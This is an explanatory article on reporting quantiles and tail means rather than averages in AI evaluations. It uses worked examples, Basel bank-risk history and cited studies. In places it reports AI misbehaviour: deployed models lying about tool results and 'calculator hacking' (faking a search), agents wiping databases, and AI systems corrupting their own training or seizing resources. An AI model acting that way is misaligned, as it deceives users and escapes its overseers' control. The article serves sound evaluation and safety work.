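# Reporting quantiles and tails rather than averages in AI capability and safety evaluations

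## What an average score leaves out

In an AI evaluation, an evaluator gives an AI system questions, prompts or tasks and scores the results. Developers use evaluations to compare models and to decide whether a system is ready for release. Most evaluations produce a single average score, but two systems with the same average can fail in different ways. One may fail every time on a few tasks, while the other fails occasionally on all of them. Quantiles and tail averages describe the worst results directly. Risk managers in finance use them to measure portfolio losses, and AI evaluators have begun to use them for harmful outputs and for agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools.

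### Items, runs and graders

An item is one test question, prompt or task. A run is one attempt by the system at one item. The grader is the program, model or person that scores the run. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, uses "task" for item and "trial" for run, and sorts graders into the same three types. The grader for a coding item may be a set of software tests. For a customer-service conversation, it is often a second language model with a written rubric, and the evaluator occasionally checks its scores against human judgment.

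Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) describes the usual overall score, the mean score, as a simple average of the scores on each question. The post splits each question's score into the average the model would reach if it answered that question infinitely many times and a random remainder that differs from run to run. Under pass/fail grading, the long-run average is the per-item success rate, the probability that a run on that question succeeds. This rate can be 90 percent on one question and 50 percent on another.

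### Mean, quantile and tail mean

Suppose three of ten items have success rates of 20, 50, and 90 percent, and the other seven have success rates of 100 percent. The mean is 86 percent. The worst 20 percent of the items, the two at 20 and 50 percent, form the lower tail. The 20 percent quantile, or 20th percentile, is the highest value in that tail, here 50 percent. (Textbooks differ slightly on small samples. This example uses the smallest value for which at least 20 percent of the results are at or below it.) The tail mean, also called expected shortfall or conditional value at risk (CVaR), is the average over the tail, here 35 percent.

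If the worst item drops from 20 to 0, the mean falls by two points to 84 and the tail mean falls by ten points to 25. The quantile stays at 50 because it depends on where the tail begins, not on how low the scores within it are.

When a high score is bad, the worst results are in the upper tail. *SHARP* (2026), a method for measuring social harm in model outputs, gives each prompt a graded harm score and reports both the 95th percentile and the average over the worst 5 percent of prompts.

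Quantiles and tail statistics add little information when each run is graded only pass or fail. If a failure scores 0 and a pass scores 1, every quantile is also 0 or 1. The 5 percent quantile is 0 when at least 5 percent of runs fail and 1 when fewer do, so it is 0 both for a system that fails 6 percent of the time and for one that fails 60 percent.

The tail mean is hardly better. Let *f* be the share of runs that fail and *a* the share that counts as the tail. When *f* is smaller than *a*, the tail contains every failure plus some successes, and its mean is 1 − *f*/*a*. With a 5 percent tail, a failure rate of 1 percent gives 0.8 and a failure rate of 2 percent gives 0.6, so the tail mean is just the ordinary mean rescaled. When *f* is at least *a*, the tail mean is 0. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (2026) states the general rule that the tail mean moves exactly with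 the mean when less-than-perfect results are rarer than the tail level. An evaluator who wants a tail therefore has to take it over a quantity that varies by degree, such as per-item success rates, the severity of harm, or the success rates of different users.

### The layers at which results vary

Items differ in difficulty, and repeated runs of the same item differ because the system samples its outputs at random. Setting the temperature (the parameter that controls this randomness) to zero does not remove all the variation between runs. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran agents five times per task, at temperature zero where the model supported it, and still found only modest consistency. They point to floating-point rounding and server load as sources of the remaining variation.

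With one run per item, the two layers add up. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives the formula

Var(mean score) = (Var(*p*) + E[*σ*²]) / *n*

where *n* is the number of items, Var(*p*) is the variance of the long-run score from item to item, and E[*σ*²] is the variance among runs of the same item, averaged over items. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the two parts data variance and prediction variance. For pass/fail results, the run variance of an item with success rate *p* is *p*(1 − *p*), which is zero for an item that the system always or never solves and largest at one half.

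Most benchmarks word each question only one way, so their average scores also leave out how much a model's performance depends on wording. In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) had one language model rephrase benchmark problems and another discard any version whose correct answer had changed. Phi-4, a small open model from Microsoft, solves 93.4 percent of a set of grade-school mathematics problems as originally worded. It solves 38.2 percent if a problem counts only when the model gets the original and every rewording right, and 99.2 percent if getting at least one version right is enough.

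The low figure depends partly on the number of rewordings, which averaged about twenty per problem across the three benchmarks, because adding more can lower it but never raise it. Each wording also got only one answer, at temperature zero, so a few of the flips may be run-to-run variation. The eight models in the study are small by current standards, with 7 to 34 billion parameters.

Repeated runs of each wording give clearer evidence of its effect. In *Rephrase Before You Act* (2026), a robot-control model succeeded in all 50 runs on the instruction "fire up the stove" but only 3 of 50 on "turn on the stove", one of the largest differences in the paper. Wording can affect an average much less. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) changed the instructions around multiple-choice questions but not the questions themselves,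 and accuracy ranged only from 83.9 to 85.3 percent across four versions.

An average score can also hide differences between groups of users. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited participants to work through retail customer-service tasks, drawn from a shared pool of 18, with an agent built on GPT-4o. The agent succeeded 45.2 percent of the time with participants in the United States. The rate was 50.6 percent for speakers of Standard American English, 39.4 percent for speakers of African American Vernacular English, and 33.4 percent for speakers of African American Vernacular English aged 55 and over. That last group had only 22 people, at four tasks each, so its figure is rough. The gap between dialects remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. A quantile over items cannot reveal this gap,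 because each item's success rate already averages over everyone who attempted it.

Scores also vary with the grader, but this variation comes from the measurement, not the system. On a sample from a safety benchmark, Messing found that the choice of judge model accounted for 43.8 percent of the variance of the average score. Multiple-choice questions with an answer key avoid this problem, and differences between items were the main source of variance there.

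### Two systems that both average 90 percent

The layers matter because two tail measures can rank the same two systems in opposite orders. Suppose that, on a test of 100 items, system A always solves the same 90 and never solves the other 10, while system B solves each item with probability 0.9.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 5th percentile of per-item success rates | 0 | 0.9 |
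| Chance of eight successes in a row on a random item | 0.90 | 0.43 |
| Variance between items | 0.09 | 0 |
| Variance between runs of one item | 0 | 0.09 |

B is far better at the 5th percentile because it has no bad items, while A has ten on which it always fails. But A is far better on the chance of eight successes in a row (pass^k with *k* = 8). A random item has a 0.90 probability of being one of the 90 on which A always succeeds, so A's chance is 0.90. B has a 0.9 chance of success on each attempt, so its chance of eight in a row is 0.9 to the eighth power, or 0.43.

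Both measures are correct, but the percentile describes someone whose task is among the hardest, while the streak describes someone who needs the same task done every day. Under A, retrying a hard task never gets it done. Under B, a retry usually works, but nobody can rely on the system for a week without checking its work. An operator could also list A's ten bad items and keep them away from the system, but there is no such list for B. Rabanser and colleagues make the same point about agents in general, that accuracy alone does not distinguish predictable failure on specific tasks from random failure at the same rate.

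A single run per item doesn't distinguish the two systems either. Both pass about 90 items and fail about 10. The two variances in the table add up to 0.09 for each system, so the formula above gives both the same standard error of three percentage points. Only a rerun shows the difference, because A fails on the same ten items again and B fails mostly on new ones.

The average is enough if every item comes up equally often in use and every failure does the same amount of harm. Each system then fails on one request in ten, and the expected harm depends only on the mean.

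### How real systems compare

NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of work on statistical models at the US standards agency, contains a close parallel to A and B. A group of language models averaged roughly 83 percent on each of two sets of questions. One set had word problems about simple tables, and the other asked whether arguments were logically valid. On the table problems, the models were more consistent on any given question but varied more from question to question, as in A. They were less consistent on any given logic question but varied less across the set, as in B.

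Most results fall between the two extremes. METR is a research organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 has a 50 percent time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, meaning that METR predicts it will succeed half the time on tasks that take a human expert that long. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeds in every run on about a third, fails in every run on about a third, and has mixed results on the rest. METR usually runs each task six times, and a model with a true success rate of 0.9 on a task will succeed in all six runs slightly more than half the time. The share of tasks on which GPT-5 can both succeed and fail is therefore probably larger than a third.

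When code is graded by automatic tests, a model tends to pass a given problem on every run or fail it on every run. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), Zhou, Wen and colleagues gave 99 recent programming problems to 16 models, five times each. On average, a model got the same result all five times on 79.7 percent of the problems. They used a low temperature and expect more mixed results at a higher one. In *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), a test of particle-physics software tasks, 82.5 percent of 280 pairs of model and task had the same outcome in all five runs.

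Other tests look more like B. GPT-5.1 made four attempts at each of the 200 questions in *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a scientific simulator. It got 42 right every time, 40 wrong every time, and had mixed results on the other 118. Yet the standard deviation of its total score between reruns was only about four points, so a fairly steady average is no evidence of steady results on individual questions. In *EVA-Bench* (2026), which tests voice agents, results varied more between runs than between scenarios on all nine metrics.

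An evaluator can hardly guess in advance which pattern a new test will show. It takes repeated runs to find out.

### Which end of the results matters

For usefulness and safe behavior, the low end of the distribution matters most. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99 percent of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1 percent would still average well. How much the low end matters depends on whether a person checks the system's work. In their view, an agent that succeeds on 90 percent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant, because a person reviews its output, yet unacceptable when it works alone.

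For dangerous capabilities, a model's best results matter most, because an attacker trying to produce a working cyberattack can discard the failures and keep the best attempt. Suppose that system C always succeeds on 10 of 100 attack tasks and never on the others, while system D has a 0.1 probability of success on each independent attempt at any task. Both average 10 percent. An attacker who tries every task twenty times still succeeds on only 10 tasks with C, but can expect to succeed on about 88 with D.

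Rewording a prompt has a similar effect. Mistral-7B, the weakest model that Thakur and colleagues tested on hard mathematics problems, solved 9.0 percent of them as originally worded, and 46.6 percent when a correct answer to any one wording of a problem counted as solving it. The test used mathematics problems rather than attacks, but an attacker who keeps rephrasing a request has the same advantage.

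The best result also depends on the software and token budget the model is given. Before its main test, METR tries the model on a small separate set of tasks, chooses the software that gives it tools and manages its steps, and fixes spurious failures. Afterwards it checks whether the token budget was large enough. An evaluator who skips this work may report a low score for a model that a more patient user could get much better results from. A best-of-twenty score can also overstate what a user would achieve, because it assumes the user can tell which attempt succeeded. It is easy to check whether a program runs, but much harder to judge a long plan whose flaws appear only when someone carries it out.

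## Choosing the summary that the decision needs

A pass/fail grade treats every failure as equally bad. This matters little on a mathematics benchmark, but an agent that issues refunds and deletes files makes both trivial and irreversible mistakes. To compare such agents, an evaluator has to score the harm from each failure and then choose how to summarize the scores.

### Two systems with unequal failures

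Suppose system E fails on 0.1 percent of requests, and each failure causes a loss of 1 unit, roughly equivalent to an apology and a second attempt. System F makes the same kind of mistake on only 0.01 percent of requests, but on one request in a million its mistake causes a loss of 10,000 units.

| Summary | Decision it suits | System E | System F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | Whether users will put up with the errors | 0.1% | 0.0101% |
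| Expected number of failures per million requests | How many staff to hire for corrections | 1,000 | 101 |
| Expected loss per million requests (mean loss × 1,000,000) | Whether total benefit exceeds total harm | 1,000 | 10,100 |
| 99.95th percentile of loss | How much to set aside per request so that it nearly always suffices | 1 | 0 |
| Tail mean over the worst 0.05% | How much protection to buy against the worst results | 1 | 20.2 |
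| Maximum loss | Whether to allow an action at all | 1 | 10,000 |
| Probability of at least one loss of 10,000 in a million requests | Whether to risk an event that must never happen | 0 | 63% |

F's expected loss per million requests comes from 100 failures with a loss of 1 each and one failure with a loss of 10,000. The worst 0.05 percent of a million requests is 500 requests. Under E, all 500 are failures, so the tail mean is 1. Under F, the 500 are all 101 failures and 399 successes, so the tail mean is 10,100 divided by 500, or 20.2.

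F fails about a tenth as often as E and has the better 99.95th percentile, yet it does ten times as much harm. No percentile up to the 99.9999th would show this. Both systems have a loss of 0 up to the 99.9th percentile, F looks better from there to about the 99.99th, and they tie at 1 from there to the 99.9999th. E has the lower tail mean at every level. Over the worst 1 percent of requests, the tail mean is 0.1 for E and 1.01 for F, and over the worst 0.01 percent, it is 1 for E and 101 for F.

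The expected loss is also an average, and it too puts E ahead, so the example counts only against averaging pass/fail grades when failures differ in severity. A narrow severity scale can mislead in a similar way. Rabanser and colleagues weight an agent's violations at 0.25, 0.5 or 1. If F's serious mistake counted only four times as much as a minor one, F would look almost ten times safer than E.

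The expected number of failures and the probability of at least one are easy to confuse. If each of *n* requests fails independently with probability *p*, the expected number is *np* and the probability of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For F's costly mistake over a million requests, the expected number is 1 and the probability is 63 percent. Clustering can lower the probability without changing the expected number. Suppose a service handles a million requests a day and has 100 costly failures on one day in every hundred, with none on the other days. The expected number is still one a day, but the chance of any failure on a given day falls from 63 percent to 1 percent. The expected number matters to a company that pays compensation for each failure, while the probability matters to one that would lose its license after the first.

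The largest observed loss depends on how many requests the evaluator tests. A test of 10,000 requests has only a 1 percent chance of including F's costly mistake, so in 99 out of 100 such tests the largest observed loss is at most 1. Engineers can often cap losses more reliably than evaluators can measure the maximum. For example, an agent whose payment card has a $100 limit cannot spend $10,000, however badly it behaves.

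### The case for the mean

Weighing a system's total benefit against its total harm requires the mean. If harms add up, total expected harm is the mean harm per request times the deployment volume (the number of requests the system handles over a stated period). This holds even when failures cluster, because expected values always add. Quantiles can't be scaled up this way. For example, F's 99.95th percentile loss is zero, and multiplying it by a million still gives zero.

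Relying on the tail mean instead can lead to more harm. Suppose F's rare mistake caused 600 units of harm rather than 10,000. F's expected loss per million requests would be 700, against 1,000 for E, but its tail mean over the worst 0.05 percent would be 1.4, against 1. A buyer who went by the tail mean would choose E, which is the wrong choice if the harms add up, because E's expected loss is 300 units higher per million requests.

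Decision theory offers a more general defense of averages. On the standard account, a rational agent maximizes expected utility, which is an average. If the loss scale already reflects how bad each outcome is, including whether anyone can reverse it, then a tail measure counts the same badness twice. The argument also holds when the size of a loss is uncertain. The evaluator then has to average over the possible values, but still doesn't need a tail statistic. Suppose the evaluator gives F's rare mistake a 90 percent chance of a loss of 600 and a 10 percent chance of a loss of 10,000. The average is 1,540, which brings F's expected loss to 1,640 and makes E the better choice.

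The mean is also easier to estimate. Anthropic recommends treating a benchmark's questions as a sample from a larger "question universe" and estimating the average score over that universe. The central limit theorem gives a simple 95 percent confidence interval, the observed mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Tail statistics are noisier. In a large sample of normally distributed scores, the standard error of the 5th percentile is about 2.1 times that of the mean. For the average of the worst 5 percent of scores, it is about 2.5 times as large, so an evaluator would need about six times as many results to estimate that average as precisely as the mean.

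Comparing two models by their means is also easy. Frontier models tend to get the same questions right and wrong, and Anthropic reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between their question scores on popular evaluations. If the two models' scores are about equally spread out, comparing them question by question removes 30 to 70 percent of the variance of the estimated difference in means. The main mistake to avoid is treating related questions, such as several about one passage, as independent. Accounting for how they are related can more than triple the standard error.

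These advantages shrink when a few failures cause most of the harm. After a million requests, the standard error of E's mean loss is about 3 percent of the mean, while F's is about as large as the mean. In 37 percent of samples of that size, F's most harmful mistake never occurs, and F's total loss is about 100, a tenth of E's. The mean is still the right quantity for adding up F's harm, but a million requests are too few to estimate it accurately.

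### When harms do not add up

Some harms are complete the first time they happen. If an agent publishes a company's private encryption key, publishing it again does almost no further harm. The useful number is therefore the probability of at least one leak over the life of the service, rather than the expected number of leaks.

Other harms begin only at a threshold. Suppose an agent passes difficult calls to human staff who can handle 40 an hour. Even if the average is 25, callers wait whenever the number goes above 40. The manager needs to know how often that happens, so the 99th percentile of calls per hour is a better guide to staffing than the mean. Quantiles suit decisions about capacity because the aim is to choose a level that is enough nearly all the time. If the harm keeps growing as the queue gets longer, the manager also needs to know how far above 40 the worst hours go.

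Averaging over requests can also mislead when good and bad results don't even out for each person. An agent that understands one dialect poorly, as in the customer-service study by Seshadri and colleagues, fails the same people every time they call, and a better result for someone else does not compensate them. A decision-maker who cares about those people needs the success rate of the worst-served users, because the mean can rise while their results get worse.

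People also disagree about how to weigh harms. An evaluator can average over several possible weights only after giving each a probability, and people may not agree on those probabilities when the question is, for example, how many billing errors equal one wrongful disclosure of a medical record. It can help to work backward by finding the ratio of harms at which the preferred system changes. F's expected loss exceeds E's whenever the rare mistake is more than 900 times as harmful as a minor one, so reviewers who put the ratio at 2,000 and at 50,000 can agree to prefer E without settling their dispute. The threshold is 400 for the tail mean over the worst 0.05 percent, and 1 over the worst 0.01 percent. A narrower tail is thus a more cautious rule, and choosing the level is a judgment about values as well as statistics.

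### Low-stakes and high-stakes settings

In *Low stakes alignment*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that average behavior is enough in low-stakes situations, where "we care very little about any small number of decisions." The average that matters is taken over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. If the inputs change, the system may do badly for a while, but retraining corrects it before the losses become large.

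Christiano also gives a formal version. Let *T* be the number of decisions, *ρ* the largest difference in expected utility that any one decision can make, and *k* the number of decisions that pass before the developer can retrain on what happened. The goal is for total utility to fall short of a well-aligned model's by at most a constant times *ρk*√*T*. The average shortfall per decision then shrinks as 1/√*T*, so a hundred times as many decisions cut it tenfold. The bound is meaningful only if *ρk*, the total damage possible before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake. Christiano notes that mathematicians can prove such bounds for simple (convex) learning problems, but that the argument for neural networks is informal.

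He was writing about training, but the condition is just as useful to evaluators. Suppose E and F each handle a million requests a week, and the developer needs a week to notice and fix a problem. The worst possible total loss before the fix is 1 million units with E and 10 billion with F. The first loss might be expensive for a large company, while the second might put it out of business. A drafting assistant whose user reads every message is usually in a low-stakes setting, but an agent that can wipe a database and its backups is in a high-stakes one, even if it has never done so.

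Low stakes do not guarantee safety. In Christiano's example, every large change has to happen in tiny steps over thousands of days, but AI systems could still cause great harm if people could not understand the steps. If the grader could not recognize the harm, neither a mean score nor a tail mean would reveal it. The low-stakes condition also fails if AI systems can quickly corrupt their own training or seize control of resources. Christiano puts such cases in a separate part of the alignment problem, "handling catastrophes," which he says he does not quite know how to formulate.

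### Why bank regulators replaced a quantile

Bank regulators relied on a quantile for years before replacing it. The Basel Committee, an international group of banking supervisors, set its first capital requirements for trading losses in 1996. Banks could calculate them from value at risk (VaR), a quantile of a portfolio's losses. A bank with a 99 percent VaR of $10 million over ten days expects to lose more than that in 1 percent of ten-day periods.

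The financial crisis of 2007–09 exposed the weakness of this measure. According to the Basel Committee's *Explanatory note on the minimum capital requirements for market risk* (2019), VaR did not count losses with a probability below 1 percent. That gave banks a reason to hold positions that looked safe in normal conditions but could lose enormous sums in rare ones. A trader who sells insurance against disasters collects steady premiums, and if a disaster is unlikely enough, the possible payout does not affect VaR. An AI developer who has to meet a quantile limit has the same incentive. Turning E into F would remove nine-tenths of the minor failures and improve the 99.95th percentile, but it would also add the most serious failure.

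Academics had made this criticism before the crisis. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) describes VaR as biased toward optimism because it gives only the smallest loss in the tail.

*Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) sets out four properties that a measure of risk should have. One is subadditivity, which means that the risk of two portfolios together is no greater than the sum of their separate risks. Quantiles can violate it. Suppose two independent services each have a 4 percent chance of losing 100 on any day. The 95th percentile of daily loss is 0 for each. But the chance that at least one of them loses 100 is 7.8 percent, so the 95th percentile of their combined loss is 100. A developer could test the two as separate products and pass a quantile limit that the combined product would fail. The tail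 mean satisfies subadditivity, so splitting a product cannot lower its total measured risk. Over the worst 5 percent of days, the tail mean is 80 for each service and about 103 for the two together, which is less than the sum of 160.

Subadditivity is open to dispute. When two banks merge, trouble in one part can bring down the other, so the merged bank may carry a risk that neither had alone. Two AI agents could create a similar risk if they began to act on each other's mistakes. The tail mean can still reflect this risk, provided the evaluator tests the agents together.

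The Basel Committee's *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2012) proposed replacing VaR with expected shortfall, the finance term for the tail mean. The committee confirmed the change in 2013 and adopted it in the 2016 standard. The current Basel Framework rules, in BIS's *Internal models approach*, still use it. The committee also moved the threshold from 99 to 97.5 percent, so banks average the worst 2.5 percent of losses. For normally distributed losses, this gives almost the same number as 99 percent VaR, 2.34 standard deviations against 2.33. The two measures diverge when extreme losses are more common than in a normal distribution.

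A limit on the tail mean also limits the quantile, because the average of the tail cannot be smaller than the loss at which the tail begins. Rockafellar and Uryasev point this out for portfolios in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, where the quantile is called VaR. But a limit on the quantile does not limit the tail mean, as F shows.

The calculation needs care when many results have the same score, as they do in most AI evaluations. F's 99.95th percentile loss is 0. If an evaluator averages only the losses above 0, the answer is 100. If the evaluator averages all the losses at or above 0, every request counts and the answer is 0.0101. Neither is the tail mean. Rockafellar and Uryasev's definition takes exactly the stated share of results, here 101 failures and just enough of the tied successes to make up 0.05 percent, which gives 20.2. Their minimization formula handles ties automatically.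 If *L* is the loss and *a* the share in the tail, the tail mean is the smallest value of

*z* + E[max(*L* − *z*, 0)] / *a*

over all thresholds *z*. For F the best threshold is 0, and the formula gives 0.0101 / 0.0005 = 20.2. When the tail share is so small that it covers only the single worst result, the tail mean equals the maximum.

A tail mean calculated from calm years is low, so bank regulators require banks to calibrate it to a period of severe market stress. They also exclude risks with too few real prices to model from the calculation, and use a stress test to set capital for those risks. An AI evaluator can treat a failure too rare to measure similarly, by assuming it happens and estimating the damage.

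### Estimating and checking a tail mean

The usual objection to the tail mean, or expected shortfall, is that it is hard to estimate and hard to check afterward. According to *Multinomial VaR Backtests* (2016), expected shortfall is harder to estimate stably than value at risk (VaR), which is a quantile of the losses. The Basel Committee's *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2013) seems to contradict this, since it gives more stable results as one reason for switching from VaR to expected shortfall. The committee was probably comparing different thresholds. In a large sample of normally distributed losses, the standard error is 3.2 times that of the mean for expected shortfall at 97.5 percent, 2.7 times for VaR at 97.5 percent, and 3.7 times for VaR at 99 percent. The tail mean is therefore noisier than the quantile at the same threshold, but less noisy than the 99 percent quantile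 it replaced. With heavier tails, it can be noisier than that quantile too, because a few huge losses dominate the average.

A forecast of a quantile is easier to check than a forecast of a tail mean. Banks backtest their risk models by comparing forecasts with what later happened, and for a quantile this mostly means counting. Suppose a developer forecasts that 1 percent of conversations will exceed a certain harm score. If the forecast is right, an auditor with 100,000 conversations should find about 1,000 above that score. To check a tail mean, the auditor has to average the harm in the worst 1,000, and one extreme case can determine the result.

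Statisticians call a quantity elicitable if some penalty for forecast errors is lowest on average when the forecast equals the quantity's true value. Squared error is such a penalty for the mean, and *On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk* (2014) gives one for quantiles. For the 95th percentile, the penalty is 0.95 for each unit the forecast is too low and 0.05 for each unit it is too high. The forecast with the lowest average penalty is then the value that losses exceed 5 percent of the time.

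No such penalty exists for the tail mean, as a small example shows. Suppose every weekday request to a service has a loss of 1, while on weekends a quarter of requests have a loss of 2 and the rest have none. The mean loss over the worst half of requests is 1 in both cases. If a suitable penalty existed, 1 would be the best forecast on weekdays and on weekends, and therefore the best forecast for an equal mixture of the two. But in that mixture, one-eighth of requests have a loss of 2 and half have a loss of 1, so the mean over the worst half is 1.25.

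This problem is less serious than it seems, because a suitable penalty does exist if the forecaster states the quantile and the tail mean together. *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk* (2015) applies this earlier result to backtesting. In the example, the quantile where the worst half begins is 1 on weekdays and 0 on weekends, so the two pairs of forecasts differ and the argument no longer applies. *Elicitability and backtesting* (2016) adds that elicitability is necessary for comparing two forecasting methods, but not for the traditional kind of backtest, which checks whether one method's forecasts were acceptable. An evaluator can therefore use the tail mean alone to check whether its measured value is below a limit, but should ask for both numbers when judging which of two forecasts of harm was better.

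Emmer, Kratz and Tasche (2013), in *What is the best risk measure in practice?*, judge expected shortfall a good measure despite these difficulties. They suggest checking it through four quantiles, so that banks can keep using backtests designed for VaR. This check works when losses grow gradually through the tail, but it can fail badly when they jump. For example, with four evenly spaced levels starting at the 99.95th percentile, the highest is just below the 99.99th. F's loss is 0 at all four levels and E's is 1, so the check would rank F as the safer system. Regulators proposed a similar compromise, setting capital by expected shortfall but still backtesting with VaR, according to *In-depth introduction*, an article on the trade site Risk.net.

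### Developers, deployers, regulators and insurers

A developer deciding on a launch usually compares a new model with the one already in use. For ordinary mistakes, the difference in mean cost is the right guide, because over so many requests the total cost will be close to its expected value. Severe mistakes need a separate limit, unless the developer is willing to let savings on minor mistakes offset them. Rabanser and colleagues take this approach by treating safety as a hard constraint. The limit has to reflect the deployment volume, since at 10 million requests a day F would make its costly mistake about ten times a day.

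A deployer has to decide whether a person will check the system's work, and that decision can reverse the ranking of two systems. Suppose reviewers miss every minor mistake but stop some of the costly ones. If they stop more than 91 percent of F's costly mistakes, F's expected loss falls below E's 1,000, although without review it is ten times E's. Reviewers may not reach that rate, because someone who approves a million harmless actions for each dangerous one may not be paying attention when the dangerous one comes. Since the ranking depends on review, the score alone cannot justify unattended use, and Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) recommends that claims about a result specify which kind of use they cover.

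A regulator acts for people who did not choose the system and may gain nothing from it, so a favorable average is weaker grounds for approval. Safety regulators in other industries often set separate limits for the worst class of failure. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. This target is an expected rate, but it covers only one class of harm, so an airline cannot offset crashes by reducing lesser harms such as lost bags. A regulator also has to expect companies to optimize for whatever it measures, which was the problem with VaR.

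An insurer needs both the mean and the tail. Expected claims set the lowest price it can charge, and the tail of its total losses determines how much it must hold in reserve. Suppose it covers 1,000 companies that each send F a million requests a year, with expected losses of 10.1 million units. If the costly mistakes occur independently, the yearly total will usually be within about 6 percent of that, and a reserve of 11 million will almost always be enough. But all 1,000 companies use the same model, so its costly mistakes may come from a flaw that affects every customer at once. If that happens once a year on average, expected losses are still 10.1 million, but the same reserve runs out in about one year in four.

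## Choosing the prompts over which a tail is defined

"The worst 1 percent" has no definite meaning until the evaluator specifies which prompts it covers. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report for that model, reports that 17.8 percent of GPT-5.5's responses to a set of deliberately difficult prompts broke the company's rules on harassment. OpenAI estimates that about 0.056 percent of responses in ordinary use would break them, before counting the effect of its other safeguards. The worst 1 percent of responses to the difficult prompts therefore all break the rules, but only about one in 18 of the worst 1 percent in ordinary use would.

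### What each set of prompts can show

| Prompts | What a failure rate on them can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| A representative sample of real requests | How often users will meet the failure if use stays the same | Failures too rare for the sample to include |
| Deliberately hard prompts | Whether the failure can happen, and whether a new model handles known problems better | How often users will meet it |
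| Requests from one group of users | How well the system serves that group | How well it serves people outside the group |
| Attacks that adapt to the system's answers | That a given attack works with a given amount of effort | How often anyone will try it, or whether a better attack exists |

A quantile needs even more care than a rate, because it depends on how many easy prompts the set contains. Suppose a model fails at least 80 percent of the time on the worst five of 50 hard prompts, so the worst tenth begins at a failure rate of 80 percent. If the evaluator adds 50 easy prompts, the worst tenth covers ten prompts and may begin at 60 percent, although the model has not changed. In a representative sample, users' requests determine the share of easy prompts, so the quantile describes actual use. Adaptive attacks have no fixed set of prompts, because the attacker writes each one after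 reading the last answer. The natural summary for them is the success rate of the best attack.

### Simulating a deployment before release

A developer knows what users ask its current model, but a new model has no users yet. OpenAI's answer, which it described in June 2026, is deployment simulation: the new model responds to real messages that people sent to an older one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, set out five steps:

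1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next response, in conditions as close as possible to the live product.
3. Search the responses automatically for kinds of misbehavior that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix the instructions for the graders, then measure how often each tracked behavior occurs. That rate is the forecast.
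5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. The researchers tracked 20 behaviors. Some involved forbidden content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and others involved deception, such as lying about a tool's results. The researchers left out business accounts, Codex (OpenAI's coding agent), temporary chats, conversations with attachments, and users who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The forecasts therefore describe the rest of ChatGPT's traffic, which may differ from the excluded conversations.

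The team registered its forecasts for GPT-5.4 before the model was released. It revised them in April 2026 after making the simulation more realistic, but before anyone on the team had looked at the real outcomes. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

Agents are harder to simulate because their tools act on files and websites that keep changing. Running an unreleased model on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict. For coding agents, the researchers used a second language model to simulate the tools' replies, with access to the original conversation, a copy of the code and a store of past replies. Another model then judged which run was real and which was simulated. It picked the simulated run as the real one 49.5 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing, compared with 11.6 percent when the simulator had none of these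 resources.

### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If a behavior occurs 10 times in 100,000 responses, a forecast with that error would be 15 or about 6.7.

The researchers compared these forecasts with OpenAI's usual test on hard prompts, which come from real conversations where earlier models misbehaved. The comparison covered nine kinds of forbidden content over three changes of model, or 27 cases. In 13 of them, the rate in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13, and the hard prompts in 7. Three of the hard prompts' six misses concerned extremist content, where no model failed on any hard prompt, so the test could not show a change. Without those three cases, the simulation's lead shrinks to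 9 out of 10 against 7 out of 10. Over all 27 cases, the simulation was right in 20 and the hard prompts in 16.

Overall, the simulation did not beat the simpler forecast that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the old one. The simulation came closer for 11 of the 20 behaviors, but its average score on the registered test was slightly worse. That test gives most weight to common behaviors, so a few of them largely decided the result. The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would rise from 65 to about 200 cases per 100,000 responses. But it predicted 127 cases of fabricated facts when the real rate was 322, much closer to the old model's rate of 268.

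The simulation was closer than an assumption of no change for 8 of the 11 behaviors whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5. This comparison favors the simulation, because assuming no change is by definition wrong by at least that factor for all 11. Nobody knows before release which behaviors will change that much.

The largest error was 21-fold, for "calculator hacking," in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but behaves as though it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the real rate was 35.2. Using the old rate of 11 as the forecast would have produced an error of only about 3-fold. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 respond again to its own users' messages. Most of the largest errors remained, so they came more from differences between the simulation and the live product than from the use of older conversations. The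 researchers estimate that with a perfect copy of the live product, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

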